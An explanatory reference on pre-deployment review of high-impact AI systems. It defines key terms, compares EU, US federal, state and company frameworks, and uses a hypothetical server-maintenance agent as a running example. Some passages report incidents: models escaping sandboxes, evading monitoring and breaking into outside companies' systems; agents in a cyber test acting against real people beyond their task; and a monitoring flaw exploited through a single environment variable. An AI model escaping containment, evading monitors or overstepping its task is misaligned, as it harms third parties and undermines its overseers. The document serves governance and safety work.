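# Pre-deployment review of high-impact AI systems: questions about capability, influence and reversibility

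## What a pre-deployment review is and who carries it out

A pre-deployment review examines an AI system before its developer releases it to the public or puts it to work inside a company. Reviewers try to find out how much harm the system could do, how well the planned safeguards would prevent it, and whether anyone could repair the damage. No single law or standard defines the practice. Companies, nonprofit testers and government institutes have developed it, mostly by voluntary agreement, and they still define some of its basic terms differently.

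Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that looks after servers. Until now the agent could read error logs and propose repairs, and an engineer made every change. The developer wants to give the agent write access to its own company's servers, so that it can install the repairs itself, and plans to sell the agent to other firms a few months later. Before anyone switches the permission on, a reviewer would put questions like these to the developer:

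- What is the worst the agent could do with write access, whether by mistake, on its own initiative or on an intruder's orders?
- How many copies will run at once, on which servers, and can they pass messages to one another?
- Does the agent hold any permission it does not need for repairs, and which outside network addresses can it reach?
- What tests show that it keeps to its task, who ran them, and did the tested version have the same tools?
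- Who can stop the agent in the middle of a job, how long does that take, and is there a clean copy of the servers to restore?

Several of these questions follow *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It recommends "least privilege", which means that an agent gets only the access its task requires. It also recommends passing network traffic through a monitored gateway and having a mechanism that can quickly block or terminate an agent. It advises developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points in the configuration around them.

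### The basic terms

The agent in the example is a *system*, which consists of a trained network (the *model*), its tools, permissions, instructions and safeguards, and the people who oversee it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives a practical reason to distinguish the model from the system: a model with no skill at cyberattack may show some once its standing instructions contain the documentation for attack software. Test scores for the model alone are therefore not enough for a reviewer to assess the agent.

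*Capability* is what a model or system can do when someone uses it well and it tries, while *propensity* is what it tends to do. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It usually refused to write harmful content, but users who got around its safeguards showed that it could. Similarly, a server agent that can wipe a disk but has never done so in ten thousand repairs has the capability but, as far as anyone has seen, little propensity.

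An *affordance* is something in a system's surroundings that gives it an opportunity to act, such as a tool, a permission, computing power or a network connection. Write access is an affordance, so the agent needs a review even though nobody has retrained it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute capabilities (what it could do given any affordances), contextual capabilities (what it can do right now) and reachable capabilities (what it could do after obtaining more affordances for itself). Their example is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, and so can find a calculator. Similarly, the server agent cannot delete a database with read access alone, but if an engineer has left an administrator's password in a log file, deletion is a reachable capability. Granting write access expands the agent's contextual and reachable capabilities but not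 its absolute ones. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing decisions that expand a system's affordances, whatever stage the system has reached.

*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. The agent's first months on the developer's own servers would count. *Public release* is when outsiders get access. "Pre-deployment" can mean before either one, so a developer that promises a pre-deployment review should say which it means.

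*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Staging 500 server faults and counting how often the agent runs a destructive command would be an evaluation. An *audit* is a systematic check, by a qualified party, of whether a company's statements are accurate or its practices meet a standard. For example, an auditor might compare the agent's actual permissions with the developer's written security policy. Usage is not settled, and Sharkey and colleagues count evaluations as part of auditing because many areas of AI safety do not yet have an agreed standard to check against.

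*Assurance* is the justified confidence that this work produces. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it, and in January 2026 they considered the lowest to be the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out that the company had materially deceived them. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

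A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for the server agent would include evidence from the staged faults and the permissions audit. It would also need to include reasons to expect good behaviour on staged faults to carry over to real ones.

### Two senses of "high-impact"

Officials use "high-impact" in two senses, and they lead to quite different reviews.

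The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact" by capability. A general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The presumption doesn't depend on what the model will be used for. Researchers use the term "frontier" AI in much the same way. Brundage and colleagues, for example, apply it to general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

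The US Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI defines a use as high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Similarly, before a Canadian federal department automates a decision about people, its officials complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the effects on rights, health and economic interests. The score places the system on one of four levels.

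A short scoring program that ranks applicants for disability benefits can be high-impact in the American and Canadian sense, though it falls far short of the EU's capability test. The EU act covers such programs separately, as "high-risk" systems. The server agent, if it runs on a frontier model, meets the EU's capability test but is not high-impact in the American and Canadian sense, because it makes no decisions about people. It could meet both definitions if it worked on a hospital's servers.

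### The reviewers

The developer's own safety staff see the most, because they can read the training records and logs and have the model before anyone else does. But they work for the company whose model they are reviewing. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which a company racing for market position also judges how much caution is enough, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early. An internal audit function, separate from the people who build the models, is a partial remedy. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), in-house auditors expose fewer secrets than an outside firm would but raise greater doubts about independence.

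Contracted outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), check a developer's claims without a stake in the launch. They usually test a version of the model over a remote connection. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these evaluators often have limited access, information and time. For the server agent, such an evaluator could measure how well the underlying model breaks into a practice network. The evaluator could not test whether the developer's own monitoring would notice the agent doing so, because a remote connection to the model gives no access to the company's internal systems.

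Embedded assessors exist to answer that sort of question. They have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and they normally work in its offices, as inspectors do in banks and nuclear plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read when they start) made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

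That is good evidence that working inside a company helps assessors, though it comes from one person who examined part of one company's monitoring. The limits were clearer in July and August, when METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors.

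Government institutes test models on the public's behalf and keep governments informed about what is coming. Britain set up the best known, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It belongs to an international network of ten members, including Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States, which are listed in its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). State testers can draw on knowledge of national security threats that private evaluators lack. Brundage and colleagues credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The institutes do not certify systems as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before its name changed in February 2025, the British institute judged the science too young for independent tests to give confident assurance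 that a system is safe, and described its results as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

Regulators make and enforce the rules that everyone else works under. They may require tests and audits without running any themselves. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

These roles overlap, and people disagree about how to divide the work. Microsoft, itself a developer, proposes in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) that internal evaluation, independent assessment and government testing should all continue, with outside scrutiny increasing as risk grows. It wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release.

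### Who makes the final decision

The developer almost always decides whether to deploy the system. For the server agent, a senior manager would read the findings and either approve deployment or refuse. Some developers also have an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to such a body.

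Outside reviewers mostly advise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment tests, but point out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments differ. The committee listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework, and argued that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government answerable to Parliament.

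A law can require developers to submit a model for testing and still leave the release decision to them. One proposed US framework would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can have a general-purpose model restricted or recalled, but developers do not need its approval to release one.

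### When a review can happen

A review may be warranted before training ends, even though nobody is using the model yet, because a half-finished model can be stolen or leaked and developers sometimes give models dangerous affordances during training. Sharkey and colleagues mention administrator rights over a supercomputing cluster and unrestricted internet access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an aspiration.

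The next point for review is before internal use, when the server agent would get its write access. The concern is what the agent might do to the company's own systems and, through them, to others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, matches safeguards to each stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access.

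Reviews have traditionally taken place before public release, and most outside testing of frontier models has happened then. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, this review is also the last chance to withhold them, because no one can recall downloaded copies.

After a major change, the earlier answers may no longer hold. The AI Security Institute's examples are a new tool such as web search, extra training for a special field, and better software for running agents released by someone else. Such software can make a system more capable than it was when the reviewers tested it, even if the developer has changed nothing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions fail. For the server agent, the conditions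 might be the model version, the list of tools and the number of copies.

The AI Security Institute now puts more weight on the early stages of development. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, argues that rapid progress in capability has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge during development itself. The paper sets out the new practices and controls that the Institute considers most urgent. The Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, but did not ask for power to impose these measures.

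Events at two AI companies that summer support the argument, because a review in the week before release would have come too late to prevent them. In July, as Charnock and colleagues recount, models in internal testing at OpenAI escaped their sandbox (a sealed test environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that internal models undergoing cybersecurity tests had reached the internet through misconfigured environments and got into the systems of three organisations.

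The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's cyber tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before it resumed most of its work. Harm can therefore occur during testing, and reviewers who ask developers about containment should be able to explain how they contain their own tests.

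### Where the practice comes from

The idea that a builder should argue for a machine's safety before switching it on comes from safety-critical engineering, especially aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability. Algorithmic impact assessment came from public administration, where the concern was that a faulty program could make an official's decision about a citizen worse. Pre-deployment review took from it the practice of asking whoever wants to run the system a fixed list of questions.

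The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The paper brought together many of these ideas in nine processes for frontier AI, including model evaluations, security controls and reporting structures for vulnerabilities. It presented them as options rather than requirements. It suggested that companies could assess risk before developing a model, before deploying it, and after a substantial change such as giving the model access to tools, as in the server agent's case.

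Company policies, and then law, have largely replaced the paper. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, developers also had to take into account the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53.

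## The questions existing frameworks put to developers

By late 2026, the developer of a frontier model may have to answer questions from a European regulator, a California emergency agency and its own safety committee, and may also have voluntarily answered questions from US intelligence officials. A reviewer can therefore usually start from an existing list of questions. These lists cover dangerous capabilities well, but very few require developers to estimate what all copies of a system could do together or to plan how to undo harm.

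To see the differences more clearly, suppose the server agent's developer also trained the frontier model the agent runs on, will use the agent on its own servers for four months, and will then sell it to 4,000 firms.

### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed public question set is the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most advanced ones. The chairs who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, and they warned that the AI Act's computing threshold might catch hundreds of models within a few years. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only this chapter.

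A signatory must give two documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The *Framework* is the company's general policy for managing risk, and the company must approve it at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. The *Model Report* covers a particular model and is due by the time that model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with the main justification.

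Before writing the report, the developer has to work out which systemic risks its model poses. Appendix 1.2.2 of the code lists six "contributing characteristics" to consider. For the server agent, a reviewer could turn them into these questions:

- **Capability-dependent:** Would the possible harm grow if the agent ran on a stronger model?
- **Reach-dependent:** Would it grow as more firms installed the agent?
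- **High velocity:** Could the agent damage servers faster than engineers could notice and stop it?
- **Compounding or cascading:** Could one failure set off others, for example because the damaged servers process payments for a bank?
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** Would repairs take extraordinary time, money or effort, or be impossible?
- **Asymmetric impact:** Could one intruder with one stolen password cause harm to thousands of firms?

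The code sets no scores or thresholds for these characteristics. Every developer's list includes four risks regardless of the answers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The six questions therefore matter most for other risks, such as an accidental outage across thousands of companies.

On capability, the Model Report must contain every test result that helps explain a systemic risk, along with human scores for comparison where they exist. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. For each relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that a reader can check, for example, whether the model failed a practice attack on a server because it lacked the skill or because the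 test software crashed.

The requirements on influence are looser. The developer describes the model's actual and expected uses, including building or supervising other models. A separate list of risk sources includes tools, computing power, the ability to run many copies in parallel, the number of users and interactions with other AI systems. But the code has no method for combining them. The server agent's developer could report 4,000 customers, 50 copies per customer and a shared channel for updates without working out what 200,000 copies could do at once.

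The central piece of evidence is a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin. The developer must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For the server agent, the developer might write that the justification holds only while each customer may run at most 50 copies and the agent can reach the internet only through a monitored gateway. If a customer then gets permission to run 500 copies, the justification no longer holds and the developer must update the report.

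Several other events also call for an update:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, tools or computing power;
- a material change in how people use it;
- a serious incident or near miss, even one that involves a similar model from another company;
- new evidence that the original tests were a poor guide to behaviour in the real world.

A developer that changes a model itself must finish the new assessment before selling the changed version. In other cases, it must finish within "a reasonable amount of time", for which the code gives no number of days. The developer's most capable models also need a new report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

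A reviewer of the server agent should notice two gaps. The first concerns timing. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. If the agent ran on a new, unreleased model, its four months of internal use could pass before the AI Office received any report on that model. The second concerns recovery. Reversibility helps determine which risks count as systemic, and a signatory must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. However, the report does not have to include a plan for repairing the damage.

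Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that gives the Commission misleading information on request faces the same maximum fine, which makes these answers more trustworthy than most. How often the Commission catches a misleading answer will depend on staffing. When the code came out in July 2025, its chairs endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

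### US federal practice

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns a single capability, cyberattack. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to design a voluntary framework for developers.

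A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If it does count, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Because the partners receive the model before its public release, the government may see it well before the public does. The order does not allow these provisions to be read as creating a compulsory licence or permit.

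An official said the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

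The big companies had read the secret framework, but most open-source developers had been left out of the preview, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

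The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The order does have three departments develop the benchmarks jointly, and the director must consult officials from other agencies. But they are all part of the executive branch and the benchmarks are classified, so independent experts still couldn't find an error in the threshold, which could let a dangerous model through.

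The federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would designate them, so they would be more clearly independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

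Later developments in Washington have brought more promises from companies but no public list of questions. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an invitation to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that a White House office was receiving informal reports from staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, an arrangement that raised concerns about the centre's independence.

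The centre's full name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that on 29 September Trump ordered the term "Super Intelligence" to replace "Artificial Intelligence", which affects searches for federal documents.

For now, a reviewer cannot borrow the federal questions, but can still usefully ask a developer whether it offered the model to the government, on what date and for how many days, and whether it then released the same version. The developer may be unable to disclose the result, but it can probably answer some of these questions.

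The federal government's other main question set, in the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, is public and mandatory, but it binds agencies instead of developers. The memorandum is also the source of the American definition of "high-impact" given earlier. Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system under realistic conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on people, the costs and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to existing systems or stop using them, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

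M-25-21 is stronger than the frontier frameworks on remedies for individuals. It requires agencies to give people affected by a decision access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Its weakness is scale, because each agency assesses its own use. If ten agencies relied on the same flawed model, each could complete its paperwork properly without anyone considering the combined effect. The server agent's developer would face these questions only through a customer, such as a federal hospital that wanted the agent to manage the servers that support its triage decisions.

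### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, though most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that because AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

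A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights from theft. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

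The most useful provision for the server agent covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The agent's four months on the developer's own servers would therefore include at least one reporting date, even though the EU might not yet have a Model Report. But the law requires developers to publish a new report only when the model itself changes, so write access, which changes only what the model can reach, would not require one. The EU code explicitly lists access to additional tools as a reason for an update.

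Senate Bill 53's definition of catastrophe also leaves out much of what this reference calls combined influence. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose the agent causes $300,000 of damage at each of its 4,000 customers, or $1.2 billion in total. That would exceed the threshold if one faulty update caused all the damage in an afternoon, but probably not if the agent made 4,000 unrelated mistakes over a year. The harm must also come from particular kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control, so an ordinary accident might not count in either case.

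The penalties are small compared with the EU's. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. That gives companies some reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California still has to make, along with which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort through incident reports.

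New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows the California model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Illinois adds an annual independent audit. The Illinois law may be the most valuable of the three for a reviewer, because an auditor can compare a company's published promises with its records.

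### Company safety policies

Developers' own policies can apply earlier than any law, because a company can ask its staff questions while a model is still in training. The answers normally go to senior managers, who are sometimes overseen by a board committee. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all begin with capability. Each describes abilities that would be dangerous, and evaluators test whether a model has them or is close. Companies revise these policies often, so a reviewer should record which version was in force on the day of the decision.

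The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Reversibility affects which categories are included, because OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other conditions, the harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but large-scale harms that are slow and repairable receive less attention as a result.

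Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how a model's capabilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. One of the policy's risk categories covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The server agent could fall into this category even without exceptional skill, so this policy comes closer than the other two to addressing influence.

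The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, for AI research and for models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff review a safety case before an external launch. For advanced AI research abilities, the review extends to large-scale internal deployments.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They supported each score with quotations and reasons. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%.

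They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. For example, if company A scores 75% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and company B scores 0% and 50%, their overall scores are 42.5% and 25%, but the ceiling is 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%. The ceiling for the real policies was 54%, three times the median score.

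| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is a good answer to a developer that calls a commitment impractical, because at least one competitor has already made that commitment. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, where even the best available commitments fall far short of the benchmark. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing frontier risks may still be in development.

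Their main findings translate readily into questions for a developer:

- Most companies scored close to zero on finding risks that nobody had listed in advance. A reviewer can ask who looks for them, and how.
- Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.
- Plans for preventing loss of control mostly described future research.
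- Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" surrounded the most important decisions, and it was often unclear who had the final say.
- The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.
- Some companies had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification.

The percentages deserve some caution. They measure written commitments, so a careless company with a well-drafted policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. Scoring also involved judgement. The criteria come from a risk management framework by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and colleagues, and someone with a different idea of good risk management might rank the companies differently. The study also predates Anthropic's rewrite. The gaps are more useful to a reviewer than the ranking, because anyone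 can check them by reading the policies.

### General risk standards and interviews

Many developers and most of their customers are not frontier companies. They usually start with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework from January 2023, which is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under the manage function, an organisation should have ways to override or switch off a system that does not work as intended, and plans for incident response and recovery. Few frontier frameworks are as direct about recovery. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and does not require it to report its answers to anyone.

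ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has a process for assessing risks and follows it, but it does not show that any particular model is safe. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how a system could affect people and society. It is useful for its questions about intended uses, foreseeable misuse and the groups who could be harmed.

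All of these methods depend on what an organisation writes down. In January 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a prototype for third-party assurance that adds an interview protocol, with separate questions for each kind of person involved with a system. It also includes a chart of who is responsible for what, a scale for rating how closely the work follows good practice, and a template for the final report. The researchers tried it on a large private firm's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources. The early results were encouraging, but neither system resembles a frontier model.

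Interviews could still help with the server agent because they might reveal problems that are unlikely to appear in any document. For example, the manager might say that an engineer can stop the agent within a minute, but the night-shift engineer might say that the stop button needs a password that only the day shift has.

### Choosing a question set

For a frontier model, the EU's Model Report is the best starting point, even if the developer has not signed the code. Its questions are public and detailed, and it requires the developer to state when its argument would fail. A reviewer working before or during internal use should add California's questions about internal risk, since the EU report may not exist yet. The reviewer should then read the company's own policy. It has little detail, but a developer cannot easily object to being asked whether it kept its own promises.

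If the system will help decide who gets a benefit, a job or medical care, M-25-21 or ISO/IEC 42005 is a better base for the review, and the compute thresholds hardly matter. The NIST framework is a reasonable choice for a company with no other obligations, as long as the reviewer insists on numbers where the framework doesn't specify them.

Reviewers will usually need to add two questions to whichever framework they start from. What could all copies of the system do together? Who would repair any damage, how, and how quickly? In the table, "Gap" means that a framework has no adequate question. The entries for Executive Order 14409 describe the order itself because the framework written under it is secret.

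| Framework | Who answers, and to whom | When | Force | Capability | Combined influence | Evidence of safety | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory developers, to the AI Office | By market release, then on material changes; every six months for top models | Voluntary code backed by binding law; fines up to 3% of turnover | Full test results, with and without safeguards | Uses, users and tools. Gap: no combined estimate | Justification, safety margin, conditions for lapse | Used to identify risks. Gap: no repair plan |
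| Executive Order 14409 | Volunteer developers, to federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Voluntary | Cyberattack only; benchmarks classified | Gap | Gap beyond cyber tests | Gap |
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies, to their own officials | Before high-impact use | Binds agencies | Fitness for the task | Effects of one use. Gap: no total across agencies | Realistic tests, impact assessment, independent review | Human review and appeal |
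| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | By release; internal-use summaries every three months | Binding; up to $1 million per violation | Catastrophic capabilities | Gap: counts single incidents | Published summaries; role of outside evaluators | Incident response. Gap: no repair plan |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the public and a state office | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Binding; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California | Gap | Similar to California | Gap: no repair plan |
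| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, with an independent auditor | Audit every year | Binding | Similar to California | Gap | Adds the independent audit | Gap: no repair plan |
| OpenAI policy (April 2025) | Staff, to company leaders | Before release; during development at "Critical" | Company promise | Biology and chemistry, cyber, self-improvement | Gap | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Used to choose categories. Gap: no repair plan |
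| Anthropic policy (February 2026) | Staff, to company leaders; reports to the public | Every three to six months | Company promise | Several dangerous abilities | Partial: reliance and access | Risk Reports | Gap: no repair plan |
| Google DeepMind policy (September 2025) | Staff, to company leaders | Before external launch and some internal use | Company promise | Critical capability levels | Gap | Safety case review | Gap: no repair plan |
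| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation, to itself | Throughout a system's life | Voluntary | General performance and limits | Broad social effects. Gap: no method for adding up | Testing and documentation | Shutdown and recovery plans |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 | Any organisation, to itself or a certifier | Throughout a system's life | Voluntary; 42001 allows certification | Gap: no frontier tests | Effects on groups and society | Management process and impact assessment | Gap: no fixed test |
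| Carnegie Mellon interview protocol | People who build, run or use a system, to an outside assessor | At each stage of the work | Voluntary prototype | Gap: no frontier tests | Gap | Interviews and ratings of practice | Gap: reviewer must add it |

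## Establishing the most the system can do

Most of the frameworks compared above begin with capability. For that question, a reviewer needs to know the most the system can do, because an average describes ordinary use. If the server agent correctly repairs 96% of staged faults, a customer knows roughly what to expect on a normal day. But an intruder who has stolen an engineer's password won't give the agent an average task. They will choose the target and rewrite the instructions after each failure until an attempt works.

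Showing that a system's capabilities are limited is also the simplest safety argument a developer can make. If skilled testers do everything they can to help an agent take over a practice network and it still fails, it matters much less how the agent would respond if told to attack. But the argument depends on how hard the testers tried, which reviewers can't tell from a score alone.

### What "maximum" has to specify

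There is no single maximum, because the result depends on what the testers give the agent. A developer that reports one should answer six questions about it:

- Model version: which saved copy of the model did the testers use, and did it still refuse harmful requests?
- Tools: did the agent have a terminal, a browser, attack software and the write access it will have in use?
- Computing power per task: how many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) could it use before the testers stopped it?
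- Attempts: how many times could it try each target?
- Further training: did anyone train the model to get better at the harmful task?
- Period: until what date, or what change, does the answer hold?

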